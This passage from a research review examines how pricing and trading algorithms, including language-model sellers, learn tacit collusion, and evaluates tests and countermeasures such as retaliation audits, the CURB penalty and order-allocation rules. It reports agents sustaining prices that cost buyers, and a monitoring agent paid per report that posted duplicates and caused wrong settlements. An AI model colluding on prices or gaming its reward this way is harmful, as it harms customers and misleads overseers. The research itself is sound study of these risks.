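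Yang also asks whether an algorithm that behaves as the theory predicts has learned the principle of collusion. The answer makes little difference to investors who trade with the algorithm, but it would matter if market conditions changed, because a speculator that has only learned to respond to certain prices may respond differently to new ones. Yang finds the learning bias plausible. In other simulations, Q-learning market makers and currency speculators also favoured safer choices.

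### Dealers who learn at the same time

In *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, Cont and Xiong (2023) studied several dealers that learn at the same time. Clients ask all the dealers for quotes, and a dealer that quotes a worse price is less likely to win the trade. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' market, clients may choose not to trade, so the dealers cannot raise their spreads without losing business.

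In Cont and Xiong's model, each dealer maximises its own discounted profit, minus a cost for holding inventory. The researchers calculated a Nash equilibrium and a collusive benchmark, in which no dealer could do better without another doing worse. They then let dealers with separate neural networks learn from their own trading, without sharing information. The resulting spreads were significantly above the Nash level, so clients paid more.

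Cont and Xiong call this tacit collusion. But in their model, a dealer's strategy sets quotes according to the dealer's own inventory. A dealer following such a strategy cannot respond to a rival's earlier price cut, so the wide spreads would need another explanation, such as incomplete learning.

### When both sides want a higher price

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how rewarding agents for their own profit can push prices up without punishment or mistakes. Its model has two agents, which represent the two sides of a market. A market maker chooses how strongly purchases and sales move the price, and a market taker chooses how much to trade. Both own shares, and neither can borrow money or sell shares it does not have.

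Each agent's reward is the change in its portfolio's value, which is its cash plus its shares at the current price. Suppose the market maker owns 60 shares and the taker 40. If a purchase raises the price by 1, the market maker's portfolio gains 60 and the taker's gains 40. The trade itself costs neither of them anything on average, because the model sets the trade price equal to the expected next price.

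Foscari and colleagues describe each reward as half competitive and half shared. In the example, the competitive part is the difference between the two gains, 20 for the market maker and −20 for the taker, and the shared part is their total, 100. Adding half of each part gives rewards of 60 for the maker and 40 for the taker. Any two rewards can be split this way, so the split alone explains little. Each agent's positive share of the total gain matters more, because whatever raises the total also raises both rewards.

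In simulations, agents that adjusted their strategies in small steps towards higher reward learned to trade so that their purchases raised the price while their sales hardly lowered it. Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of learning rules reaches such strategies in finite time, as long as each step makes progress on average. The price then drifts further and further above the level it would have if trades did not affect it. Agents that maximise long-run wealth have the same incentive as those that look only one step ahead.

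This overpricing is not a supra-competitive outcome as defined here, because neither agent could do better for itself in a single round by deviating. It arises because the reward counts the value of shares as well as cash. The agents' combined cash never changes, so their entire combined gain comes from valuing the same shares more highly. If the reward counted only cash, one agent's gain would be the other's loss.

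The effect harms people outside the model who rely on prices, such as, in Foscari and colleagues' example, farmers who grow too much wheat because its price has risen for no good reason. The model leaves out forces that could pull prices back down, so they do not predict that real prices would rise forever. They predict that the effect disappears when every long position has a matching short position, as in prediction markets, because the two sides together then gain nothing from a price rise.

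### How much the future counts

Two agents with the same reward function can learn to behave differently if their designers choose different discount factors, because the threat of later punishment deters only an agent that values future profit. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit index fell from more than 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.95 to less than 0.2 at 0.35.

Dou and colleagues varied the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95. With little noise, a higher value led to more collusion, as one would expect if punishment supports it. With much noise it made hardly any difference, because an agent that underestimates aggressive trading does so however much it cares about the future. Changing several features of the market can therefore help to distinguish the two routes:

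| Change | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| Higher discount factor | Rises | Hardly changes |
| More speculators | Falls, from four speculators on | Falls |

Frick's sellers maximise their average reward per period, so a profit far in the future counts as much as one today. This is a natural choice for an owner who plans to use a program for a long time, but it also gives the threat of punishment the greatest possible weight.

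### Exploration and the speed of learning

The two-price example for Calvano and colleagues' market shows how limited exploration can keep prices high. Suppose both sellers have no memory, a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. Both charge the low price and correctly estimate that it earns 0.223, while a high price would earn 0.118. By chance, both try the high price in the same round and earn 0.337. This raises their estimates for the high price to 0.228, so both now prefer it and keep charging it.

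A price cut would now earn 0.368, but each seller still values the low price at 0.223, which is what it earned when the rival's price was low too. A seller has to try the low price about three times while its rival's price stays high to correct this estimate enough to switch. If exploration ends before that, both prices stay high. With a learning rate below about 0.48, trying the high price together once would not have made the sellers switch to it.

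Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated electricity markets and attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to this kind of imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves conditions under which high prices persist when Q-learning sellers explore only a limited amount. It also gives a minimum probability that such prices emerge, for any number of sellers and any finite set of prices. Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude, and add that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing.

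Exploration usually reduces the owner's profit, because the program tries random prices. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, therefore lets two owners choose how much their Q-learning programs explore. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, price competition and auctions, both owners earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff in every equilibrium. In simulations, however, the owners tend to choose more exploration than is best for them jointly. Letting owners choose may therefore reduce collusion, but it does not eliminate it.

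The learning rate affects the two routes differently. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues report that a higher rate increases profits from the learning bias because it gives recent bad luck more influence on the speculators' estimates. Exploration matters little for this route. In the punishment route, speculators that explore more need a lower learning rate to keep their high profits.

The speculators in the main experiments all used the same algorithm and settings, which made collusion easier but was not essential to it. When Dou and colleagues let speculators learn their own learning rates, the speculators could settle on less accurate learning, even though either could have earned more by being the only one to switch to a better algorithm. Dorner describes a comparison in which a faster deep Q-learning agent exploited a slower Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

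### Learning from actions not taken

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the action the agent has just taken. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call this asynchronous learning. With synchronous learning, the agent also works out what every other action would have earned and updates those estimates too.

In the two-price example, a synchronous learner would calculate after a single round that a low price would have earned 0.368 instead of 0.337. Its estimate for the low price would keep rising, without experimenting, until it cut its price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that sellers who give no weight to future profit end up at competitive prices when they learn synchronously and can perfectly calculate what other prices would have earned. With the same reward but asynchronous learning, their prices can come close to the monopoly level.

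Synchronous learning requires a seller to know its rival's price and how customers would have reacted if the seller had charged a different price. Dou and colleagues used asynchronous learning because it doesn't require this knowledge, and they warn that a wrong model of the market would lead to wrong updates. The firms that ignored their rival when estimating demand made this kind of error, which raised their prices.

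## Testing whether the fear of retaliation sustains the outcome

Learned punishments and learning mistakes can lead to the same high prices. To tell them apart, researchers make one trained agent break the pattern and watch how its rival responds. If the rival's retaliation makes the deviation lose money, fear of retaliation could be keeping prices high.

### A forced price cut

The standard test has four steps:

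1. Stop all learning and exploration, so that the agents' policies no longer change, and let prices settle.
2. Make one agent deviate, usually for a single round, and then let it return to its own policy.
3. Record both agents' prices until they settle again.
4. Compare the deviator's discounted profit with what it would have earned without deviating.

Calvano and colleagues made one seller cut its price to the most profitable level, given the rival's last price. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically lowered its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3% to 4%.

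They interpreted this response as punishment, partly because it made price cuts unprofitable. After a small cut, both sellers also then charged even less, which seemed hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to the level where they had settled before. Sellers without memory, which cannot retaliate, priced only slightly above the competitive level.

### What a single cut leaves untested

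Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern. A seller that remembers the last pair of prices has a planned response to each of 225 possible pairs. A forced price cut reveals only the few responses used as prices return to their old level, and any of the others might make a different deviation profitable.

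Suppose both sellers charge 1.775 and each earns 0.322 per round. If the first cuts its price to 1.60, the second drops to 1.473, and the cut loses money. But suppose the second also charges 1.925 whenever, in the previous round, it charged 1.925 and the first charged 1.66. If the first seller reached this pair of prices, it could stay there and earn 0.412 every round, and the standard test would never detect this.

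With only two possible prices, each seller has 16 strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check them all. In their simulations, a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. With 15 prices, a seller has more than 10^264 strategies, far too many to check one by one.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, each for two million rounds. They first repeated the standard test, which forces one seller to cut its price. The rival then lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30. Both sellers returned to their old prices in 98% of pairs. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the seller that made it gained an extra 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

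They then forced one seller to raise its price to 1.925 instead. In 960 pairs the rival again responded by charging less, about 1.51 on average, and prices recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises lead to the same price wars as cuts. A seller benefits when its rival charges more, so it has no reason to deter a price rise. These results do not rule out punishment, however, because a punishment rule may treat any departure from the usual price as a breach.

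The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. Once the policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so the sellers must eventually repeat themselves, either at constant prices or in a cycle. In 89% of the pairs of trained sellers, every starting point led to the same final prices or cycle, so these sellers would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance.

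For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled Q-tables with random numbers. Even these untrained sellers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

The initial price drop is harder to dismiss. Sellers using a random table would respond to a deviation with an average price of about 1.70, the middle of the available range, but the trained sellers dropped their prices to around 1.5. Training had therefore taught them to charge low prices in unfamiliar situations. The unintended punishments by Dou and colleagues' speculators worked in a similar way.

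In another test, the trained sellers faced a rival programmed to play grim trigger, starting from a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut it, which led to permanently low prices. This shows that the sellers had not learned to recognise threats in general. The result is weaker evidence of how they treat their own partner, whose usual price may have been different.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent. Both fit in the same table of 225 entries, so the sellers' memory was not the obstacle.

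### The most profitable deviation

Calculating the best possible deviation avoids having to guess which one to test. A frozen partner's next price depends only on the last pair of prices, so the deviator faces a single-agent problem with 225 states. The value of each state is

V(last prices) = highest value over own price p of [profit now + 0.95 × V(new prices)]

where the partner's table supplies its current price. A computer can solve these equations exactly. The difference between the solution and what the agent earns under its trained policy is the best-response gain. The calculation allows for everything the partner will do in response, including retaliation.

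Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that sellers could gain 17.5% on average by switching to a best response. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using one, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. The threat of retaliation deterred a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy, but a seller that planned ahead could profit by deviating.

The 17.5% gain is surprisingly large, because a seller that undercut a partner who never reacted would earn only about 0.035 more on a profit of 0.322, or 11%. Averaging percentages over pairs with unequal prices could explain part of the difference, but the best deviations probably also lead the partner to charge more than usual. If so, much of the gain comes from gaps in the partner's table, like the one in the example above.

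Such gaps are likely because sellers visit fewer price pairs as exploration fades, which leaves the table entries for the other pairs poorly trained. Neither seller tries the profitable deviations, so neither corrects its estimates. A real competitor would also struggle to find these deviations unless it had a copy of the partner's program or could experiment against it for a long time.

Calvano and colleagues got very different results. In about half of their runs, both sellers used best responses in the situations that arose, and the average seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier calculation changed only one price at a time and then assumed a return to the old policy. But Calvano and colleagues say they compared each strategy with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should also cover longer plans, so the two results are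 not yet fully reconciled.

Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average best-response gain fell to 10.4%.

An exact solution may be impractical for larger programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one agent while its rivals' strategies stay fixed. If a learning algorithm is sophisticated enough to sustain high prices through punishment, it should also be able to learn to exploit a rival that does so. In that study, the retrained agent learned to do this using a deviation more complex than a single price cut. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, because the agent might have learned badly.

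### Meeting strangers

Rematching tests whether a seller's behaviour depends on the partner it trained with. Researchers train several pairs separately, freeze the policies, and then match sellers from different pairs. Eschenbaum and colleagues did this in a version of the market with 20 prices. Sellers with a collusion index of 0.70 to 0.87 in training fell back to the Nash level on average when matched with new partners. More time together did not restore collusion as long as their policies stayed frozen.

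Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches. The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to the average price falling from 1.775 to about 1.53. If every seller charged the average price, buyers would gain about 0.21 per potential buyer, while the two sellers together would lose about 0.15.

The original pairs may have punished price cuts despite this collapse. Many different strategies can support the same high price, and two sellers with different punishment rules could keep triggering each other's punishments. Eschenbaum and colleagues found pairs that had settled on identical prices but responded differently to a price cut.

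Even strangers that had charged the same price with their old partners scored only 0.138 in the audit. Two strangers that had charged that price in every round would keep charging it if they started there. But the audit started them from all 225 price pairs, and from most of these they did not return to that price.

Cooperation may recover if sellers can keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers without exploration, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The sellers settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, though at a somewhat lower index. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw a recovery but considered it too slow to be practical in a real market.

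They also found that high prices can survive rematching if each seller observes only its own last price. In several of the markets they tested, especially those with higher costs, these sellers learned high prices and charged almost exactly the same against sellers they had not trained with. This is nearly inevitable, because a frozen seller that cannot see its rival's price will charge the same sequence of prices whoever it meets. It also cannot detect a price cut and punish it, so high prices that survive rematching may be easier to undercut than those that collapse.

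Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. In the standard experiments, competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a simple alternative performs better. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, Den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

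### Retaliation in a share sale

In a later study, Koulouris and Campajola found stronger evidence of punishment among share-selling agents with memory. Each agent again had 100 shares to sell over ten periods. The ten trained pairs sold more slowly than in the Nash equilibrium, which lowered their costs at the expense of the buyers.

To find a profitable deviation, Koulouris and Campajola trained new agents against a fixed schedule, the average of what the original agents had sold in each period. The new agents learned to sell at a lower cost than if they had copied the schedule. Koulouris and Campajola then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of the new agents' plan. From the second period on, that agent followed its own policy again.

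The rival sold more than usual in periods two to five and less later on. This lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell. Koulouris and Campajola compared three costs for the deviator:

| Deviator's first trade | Rival's behaviour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | As usual | C_B |
| Forced | Keeps to its usual schedule | C_0 |
| Forced | Responds as it has learned to | C_R |

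The gain from an unpunished deviation is G = C_B − C_0, and the loss from the response is H = C_R − C_0. H was larger than G in all 10,000 cases, so the deviation was never profitable.

These cases came from only ten pairs, each tested in both roles over 500 episodes. Because there were almost no random price changes, the episodes for a given pair and role were nearly identical, so they amount to about 20 separate comparisons. The results were all in the same direction, which is still strong evidence for this particular deviation.

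On average, the rival responded to a deviation by changing its sale in any one period by roughly a tenth of a share or less. Moving even 0.4 of a share from the end of the sale to the beginning would raise the deviator's cost by only about 0.3%, and the gain from deviating was even smaller.

Two points support Koulouris and Campajola's view that the rival was punishing the deviator rather than just adapting to it. First, a self-interested trader would probably have slowed its selling. With two periods left in the Nash equilibrium, for example, each trader sells four ninths of its own remaining shares plus a number equal to one ninth of its rival's remaining shares, so it sells less when its rival has already sold more. Second, Koulouris and Campajola found nearby schedules that would have been better for the responding agent and less harmful to the deviator.

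Two of their other arguments add less evidence. They checked whether the change in the rival's timing was large enough to cause the required loss, but this follows mathematically once H is at least as large as G. They also note that similar deviations became rarer late in training, as one would expect if punishment deterred them. But the agents were also exploring less over most of that period, which would make unusual trades rarer anyway.

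### Why both results can hold

The audit and the share-selling study seem to disagree about punishment, but their results for simple deviations are similar.

| | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Koulouris and Campajola |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Repeated pricing with no fixed end | Selling shares over ten periods |
| Learners | Q-tables that use the last pair of prices | Neural networks that use the history of the sale |
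| Simple deviation | One-round price cut, unprofitable in 92% of pairs | Forced first trade, unprofitable in every case |
| Best deviation against a partner that can react | Gains 17.5% on average | Not calculated |

Koulouris and Campajola's deviator trained against a schedule that could not react, so its plan did not account for retaliation. The test used only the first trade of that plan. An agent trained against the responsive rival, with the rival's policy frozen, might find a way to profit, perhaps by deviating later.

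Neither trader can retaliate against what the other does in the ninth period, for instance, because both must sell everything they have left in the tenth. If both were splitting their remaining shares equally between the last two periods, as at the joint optimum, either could gain by selling 58% of its remaining shares in the ninth instead. The trained agents may already have been selling faster than that near the end, so it is unclear whether either could still have gained this way.

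The networks may also have learned to punish more consistently than the Q-tables. A network adjusts its responses to many similar situations at once, while a Q-table learns each entry separately and can have poorly trained entries next to well-trained ones. Calculating or training a best response to the networks would show whether their punishment is more consistent.

### How much a failed deviation proves

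Frick applied the standard test to sellers that used neural networks and could charge any price within a range. The 36% reported earlier is the share of individual sellers' deviations that were unprofitable after 50,000 periods (95% confidence interval: 30% to 43%). Most of these deviations were also unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of deviations were already unprofitable. At the Nash price, no deviation is profitable, whether or not the rival retaliates. Unprofitable deviations are therefore evidence of collusion only if prices are high and the rival's response makes them unprofitable.

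The gains from profitable deviations in Frick would be tiny even without retaliation, so their size does not show that the rival came close to deterring them. Frick's sellers reached an average profit index of about 0.3, which corresponds to a price of about 1.56. At that price, the best one-round cut raises profit in that round by only about 1% if the rival does not retaliate. Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, which reduces it to about 0.01%.

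Where deviations were unprofitable, the rival typically punished for one period, and prices then rose gradually. In one run that Frick examined closely, the sellers forgave small deviations, but after larger ones, prices stayed near the Nash level. Most pairs in the audit instead returned to the same prices from any starting point. In about a fifth of the simulations where deviating was profitable, the rival also punished, but too mildly to deter it.

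Frick also trained sellers with proximal policy optimisation, the method that Koulouris and Campajola used for their share sellers. Frick's sellers reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 periods, but they charged high prices whatever their rivals did. The same learning method can therefore produce retaliation in one market and none in another.

### High electricity prices with and without a threat

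*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) combines three tests in a simulated market with four power generators. Each generator submitted bids, and the market operator chose the cheapest combination that the transmission lines could carry. Customers bought the same amount at any price.

| Test | What Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did | What they expected from tacit collusion |
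|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Made one generator maximise its immediate profit | Rivals bid lower for a while, reducing its profit, and then return to their old bids |
| Short-sightedness | Retrained the generators with little memory and little weight on future profit | Lower prices and profits |
| Short-term temptation | Let all generators respond to each other by maximising immediate profit | The first deviator gains, but its profit later falls below the original level |

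The study trained generators in 18 versions of the market and selected three for testing. In these three, prices were above the competitive level and reasonably stable, and at least one generator could gain in the short run by deviating. During training, the networks that evaluated the generators' bids could use information about the whole market, so the generators were not fully independent learners.

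Seredyński and Tsaousoglou judged that both markets with low demand passed all three tests. In one, all three rivals retaliated against the deviator. In the other, two did so while the third barely reacted, possibly because its help was not needed. The market with medium demand failed every test despite its high prices. They attributed those prices to transmission limits, which left some generators with little competition.

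The short-sighted generators in the low-demand markets no longer retaliated, which Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count as support for collusion. Contrary to expectation, however, their bids did not consistently fall. High bids therefore did not depend on the threat of retaliation, even where the original generators had learned to retaliate. Transmission limits could keep bids high without that threat, and customers would still pay more than in a competitive market.

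## Penalties, market rules and instructions meant to prevent collusion

If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, training agents not to retaliate should bring prices down. This would do little about the electricity generators whose bids stayed high without any threat of retaliation. In that case, a designer would have to change how the market allocates customers or payments. When traders are built on language models, their owners can also reword the instructions that state the goal.

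### A penalty for retaliating

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB. It penalises an agent to the extent that its behaviour depends on whether a rival has just defected:

reward = own profit − λ × D

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and D is a number between 0 and 1. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between each price's probability after the rival has defected and its probability after the rival has cooperated. If a seller chooses the low price 90% of the time after a rival's price cut and 10% of the time otherwise, the probabilities of the low and high prices each change by 0.8, so D is 0.8. A seller that ignores its rival has a D of 0.

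In the pricing experiments, a price below the median of recent prices counts as a defection, and the program estimates D from the last 500 rounds. CURB also uses "belief injection", which adds five invented experiences to each agent's training data every 100 rounds. In these experiences, the agent cuts its price and the rival does not retaliate.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 training runs per setting. Without CURB, the two sellers charged about 1.82 and had a profit index of 0.88. With λ at 0.2, they charged almost exactly the Nash price and the index fell to 0.003, while a λ of 0.05 made little difference. These values of λ are on a scale where each seller's profit at the joint optimum is 1. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only when λ was raised to 0.5, and the same strength eliminated collusion between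 two firms that chose quantities. CURB also substantially reduced the index for sellers that used neural networks.

Both parts of the method were necessary. At a λ of 0.2, the penalty alone only partly lowered the index, and belief injection alone hardly changed it.

### A gap in the proof

The theory behind CURB comes from Abreu's work on simple penal codes. A simple penal code consists of a normal pattern of play and a punishment for each player who departs from it, chosen so that following the code is always in each player's interest. Grim trigger is one example. According to Sivachandran and Paleja's theorem, if λ is large enough and the penalised agents settle on a simple penal code, that code contains no punishment. The theorem assumes two agents with a finite set of actions, exact knowledge of the probabilities in D, and a test for defection that is rarely wrong. It does not guarantee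 Nash prices, because two sellers might each keep charging the high price whatever the other does. Belief injection is meant to prevent this.

The two-price example for Calvano and colleagues' market shows a gap in the proof. Suppose both sellers play grim trigger and the discount factor is 0.95. Each seller's D is 1, so it pays the penalty λ in every round, whatever it charges in that round. The discounted penalties total 20λ. Keeping the price high is worth 6.74 − 20λ, and cutting it is worth 4.61 − 20λ. Because the penalty is the same in both cases, sellers playing grim trigger still do better by keeping the price high, however large λ is.

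In their proof, Sivachandran and Paleja compare the seller's policy with one that never retaliates and therefore never incurs the penalty. But a Q-learner compares individual actions rather than whole policies, and the penalty is the same for every action. Sivachandran and Paleja note in the proof that the penalty leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

Even without this gap, the theorem would not cover the experiments, because it requires λ to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible profit in a round. That difference is about 1 on the scale used in the experiments, where the largest λ was 0.5.

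CURB nevertheless worked in the simulations, perhaps because the penalty disturbs learning. When D rises, the agent's estimates for the prices it is using fall. Its estimates for prices it has not tried recently stay the same, so those prices start to look better. The agent then experiments more, while the injected experiences steer it toward price cuts. If this explanation is right, CURB's success may depend on how the agents learn, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will work for agents that learn differently.

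### Who would install it

Sellers have no reason to adopt CURB voluntarily. In the main experiment, the two sellers together lost about 0.20 per potential buyer, while buyers gained about 0.31. A seller that adopted it alone would lose even more, at least for a while. If it kept charging 1.925 and its rival learned to charge 1.66 without fear of retaliation, its profit would fall from 0.337 to 0.200, below the 0.223 it would earn if both charged the Nash price. A regulator or marketplace would therefore have to require the penalty and check that sellers' training code includes it.

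The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition. When a rival cuts its price, a seller that maximises only its immediate profit usually cuts its own price too, and buyers benefit. D cannot distinguish this from punishment. If two sellers' costs rise and fall together, their prices will also move together, and each may appear to be reacting to the other. The experiments avoided this problem by keeping costs and demand constant.

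The penalty can lower prices only if retaliation is keeping them high. Frick's sellers that charged high prices whatever their rivals did would have a true D of 0. So would sellers without memory, although an estimate from 500 rounds could be above zero by chance. In these cases, only belief injection could lower prices, and it had little effect on its own in the main experiment. It also uses the simulator's demand formula to calculate what a price cut would have earned, whereas a real seller would have to estimate this. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether CURB would work against collusion that does not rely on punishment.

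### Sending more customers to the better quote

A marketplace can change how it allocates customers without access to the sellers' code, for example by giving cheaper sellers more prominence. Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under such a rule and then tested them in the ordinary market. The index was only 0.07, but one seller charged 1.45 and the other 1.72. Their test measures whether competitive behaviour survives after the rule is removed, though a real marketplace could keep the rule.

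Wu and colleagues apply the idea to dealers. In their main simulation, ten dealers each choose a half-spread between 1 and 7 ticks, where a tick is the smallest price step. The trading venue normally divides customer orders equally among them, so a dealer that quotes a better price gains no customers. Its most profitable half-spread is therefore 7 ticks, whatever the others do. This makes wide spreads the Nash equilibrium, and the dealers need neither threats nor learning mistakes to sustain them. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found no sign of later punishment when they forced dealers to undercut their rivals.

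Wu and colleagues' order-flow contract, called SOFA, temporarily changes the allocation rule:

1. The venue uses recent public prices to judge whether the market is calm.
2. If it seems calm enough, the venue announces the strength of the intervention, u, before the dealers quote. A budget limits interventions to about one decision in five.
3. Once the dealers have quoted, the venue divides the orders, giving each dealer a share of (1 − u/2) × 1/10 + (u/2) × w.

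The weights w sum to 1 across all dealers. A dealer's weight falls by a factor of about 55 for each tick by which its half-spread exceeds the best one. At u = 0.8, a dealer that quotes a half-spread of 6 ticks while the other nine quote 7 gets 40% of the orders instead of 10%. Its expected spread income per customer order rises from 0.7 to 2.4 ticks.

The contract targets calm periods because dealers need wider spreads to cover their risks in volatile ones. Wu and colleagues also found that intervening all the time greatly increased the dealers' inventory penalties.

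### Letting dealers adapt to each rule

A rule that works on dealers with frozen policies may stop working once the dealers adapt to it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 20 populations of dealers without any intervention and saved a copy of each. Starting from each saved copy, they trained the dealers further under each rule separately, with the same amount of training for every rule. They then tested all the rules on the same price paths.

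To isolate the effect of timing, they compared SOFA with a version that used the same intervention strengths in random order. In a second test, they showed dealers the previous announcement instead of the current one. In a third, they gave the orders that each quote had earned to a different dealer.

| Change to the contract | Increase in customers' cost in calm periods |
|---|---|
| Random timing | 0.040 ticks |
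| Dealers see the previous announcement | 0.034 ticks |
| Orders go to the wrong dealer | 0.224 ticks |

All three changes raised costs in all 20 populations. Sending orders to the wrong dealer raised costs the most, as one would expect, because a dealer then had no reason to quote a better price.

The benefit of good timing was consistent but small, at less than 1% of the cost of trading in calm periods. It also came at the expense of customers who traded in volatile periods:

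| | Half-spread with random timing | Half-spread with SOFA | Change in total cost per simulated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | 6.347 | 6.307 | −48 |
| Volatile periods | 6.309 | 6.440 | +66 |
| All periods | 6.342 | 6.351 | +18 |

SOFA moved interventions from volatile periods to calm ones, so dealers faced less competition during volatility. Customers paid slightly more overall. This timing is worthwhile only for a venue that weights costs in calm periods more than 1.38 times (66/48) as heavily as costs in volatile ones.

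Wu and colleagues suggest that such a weighting could make sense if the venue's concern grows with the square of the part of the spread that risk does not explain. Costs in calm periods should then count about 1.57 times as much. This may be reasonable for an operator that wants to target unjustified margins, but it does little to help a customer who has to sell during a crisis.

The trade-off was less severe in some other versions of the market. When 5% or 10% of orders followed the best quotes without intervention, SOFA's timing reduced the total cost for customers. These versions are arguably more realistic, because real customers often look for the best price, but Wu and colleagues did not test larger shares.

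In the main experiment, dealers could adjust their behaviour only through a small addition to a frozen policy, and a shared network evaluated their decisions during training. When dealers learned fully independently, the average effect of good timing was still positive but too uncertain to rule out zero. When dealers could relearn their whole policy with a shared evaluator, most of the reduction in calm-period costs came from intervening at all, and better timing added less.

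### Paying for reports or for evidence

A market's payment rule can also reward the wrong kind of work. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a prediction market with up to 60 contracts, each paying out if a particular dataset was released within 12 days. A monitoring agent looked for evidence, traders used it to price the contracts, and a reviewer decided which contracts should pay out.

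When the agent was paid for every report it posted, it also posted copies of reports it had already found. Reviewing the copies left the reviewer less time to check the facts. Over 40 simulated markets, wrongly settled contracts, which cost the traders on the losing side money, averaged 2.22 per market, compared with 0.80 when the agent was paid only for new evidence.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation. They assumed that copies add no information and use up the reviewer's time, so paying for them was likely to do harm. The experiment illustrates how a reward can miss the intended objective, but it cannot show how serious the problem would be in a real market.

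Fixing the payment rule also did little for the market as a whole. Chen and colleagues' overall objective adds up the improvements in price accuracy and subtracts 0.5 for each wrongly settled contract. The reduction in errors should have raised it by about 0.7, but it rose only from 2.62 to 2.71, so the price-accuracy part must have fallen by about 0.6.

In a smaller test, two versions of the language model Claude read the news for the traders. The copied reports hardly affected the accuracy of either model's forecasts, but they may have changed who profited. When the monitoring agent was paid for new evidence, traders represented by the stronger model earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by the weaker one, compared with only 2.9 more when the agent was paid per report. The test covered six simulated markets, too few for a precise estimate.

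### Objectives written in words

A language model can trade without any training in the market. It chooses prices based on the market's history and its owner's instruction about what to achieve. In these experiments, nobody trains the model on its profits, so the instruction takes the place of the reward.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model sellers in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market. Both received instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The sellers could see past prices and leave notes for themselves, but they could not communicate with each other. Prices quickly rose above the Nash level.

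A few words in the instructions affected how high prices rose. One version warned against actions "which undermine profitability", while the other mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were higher with the first version, and the sellers' profits came close to the joint optimum. In an August 2026 update of the study, Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2.

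To test whether concern about price wars raises prices, researchers returned to an earlier point in a simulation and replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged substantially more, so this concern does contribute to high prices.

Whether a price war would really follow matters less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reprints Fish and colleagues' estimates of how the sellers reacted to each other. With the wording that led to higher prices, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 0.10 charged only about 0.01 less in the next round, and the effect then halved with each round. If a seller cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one round, a reaction of this size would cost it about a third of what it had gained. Large cuts might provoke a stronger reaction than the average, but these sellers may also have feared a price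 war that would never have come.

Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Both studies ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each wording. Garra's main comparison uses seven of these runs per wording. The average price was 1.73 with the warning about profitability and 1.40 with the remark about lower prices. The price indices were 0.57 and −0.17, so the second group charged less than the Nash price. If all sellers charged their group's average, the warning would cost buyers about 0.30 more per potential buyer than the remark, and the two sellers would earn an extra 0.24.

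An owner comparing these results would prefer the warning about profitability. But in both studies the two sellers always had the same instructions, so the results do not show whether the warning would benefit an owner whose rival used different ones.

### Urgency and oversight in an auction

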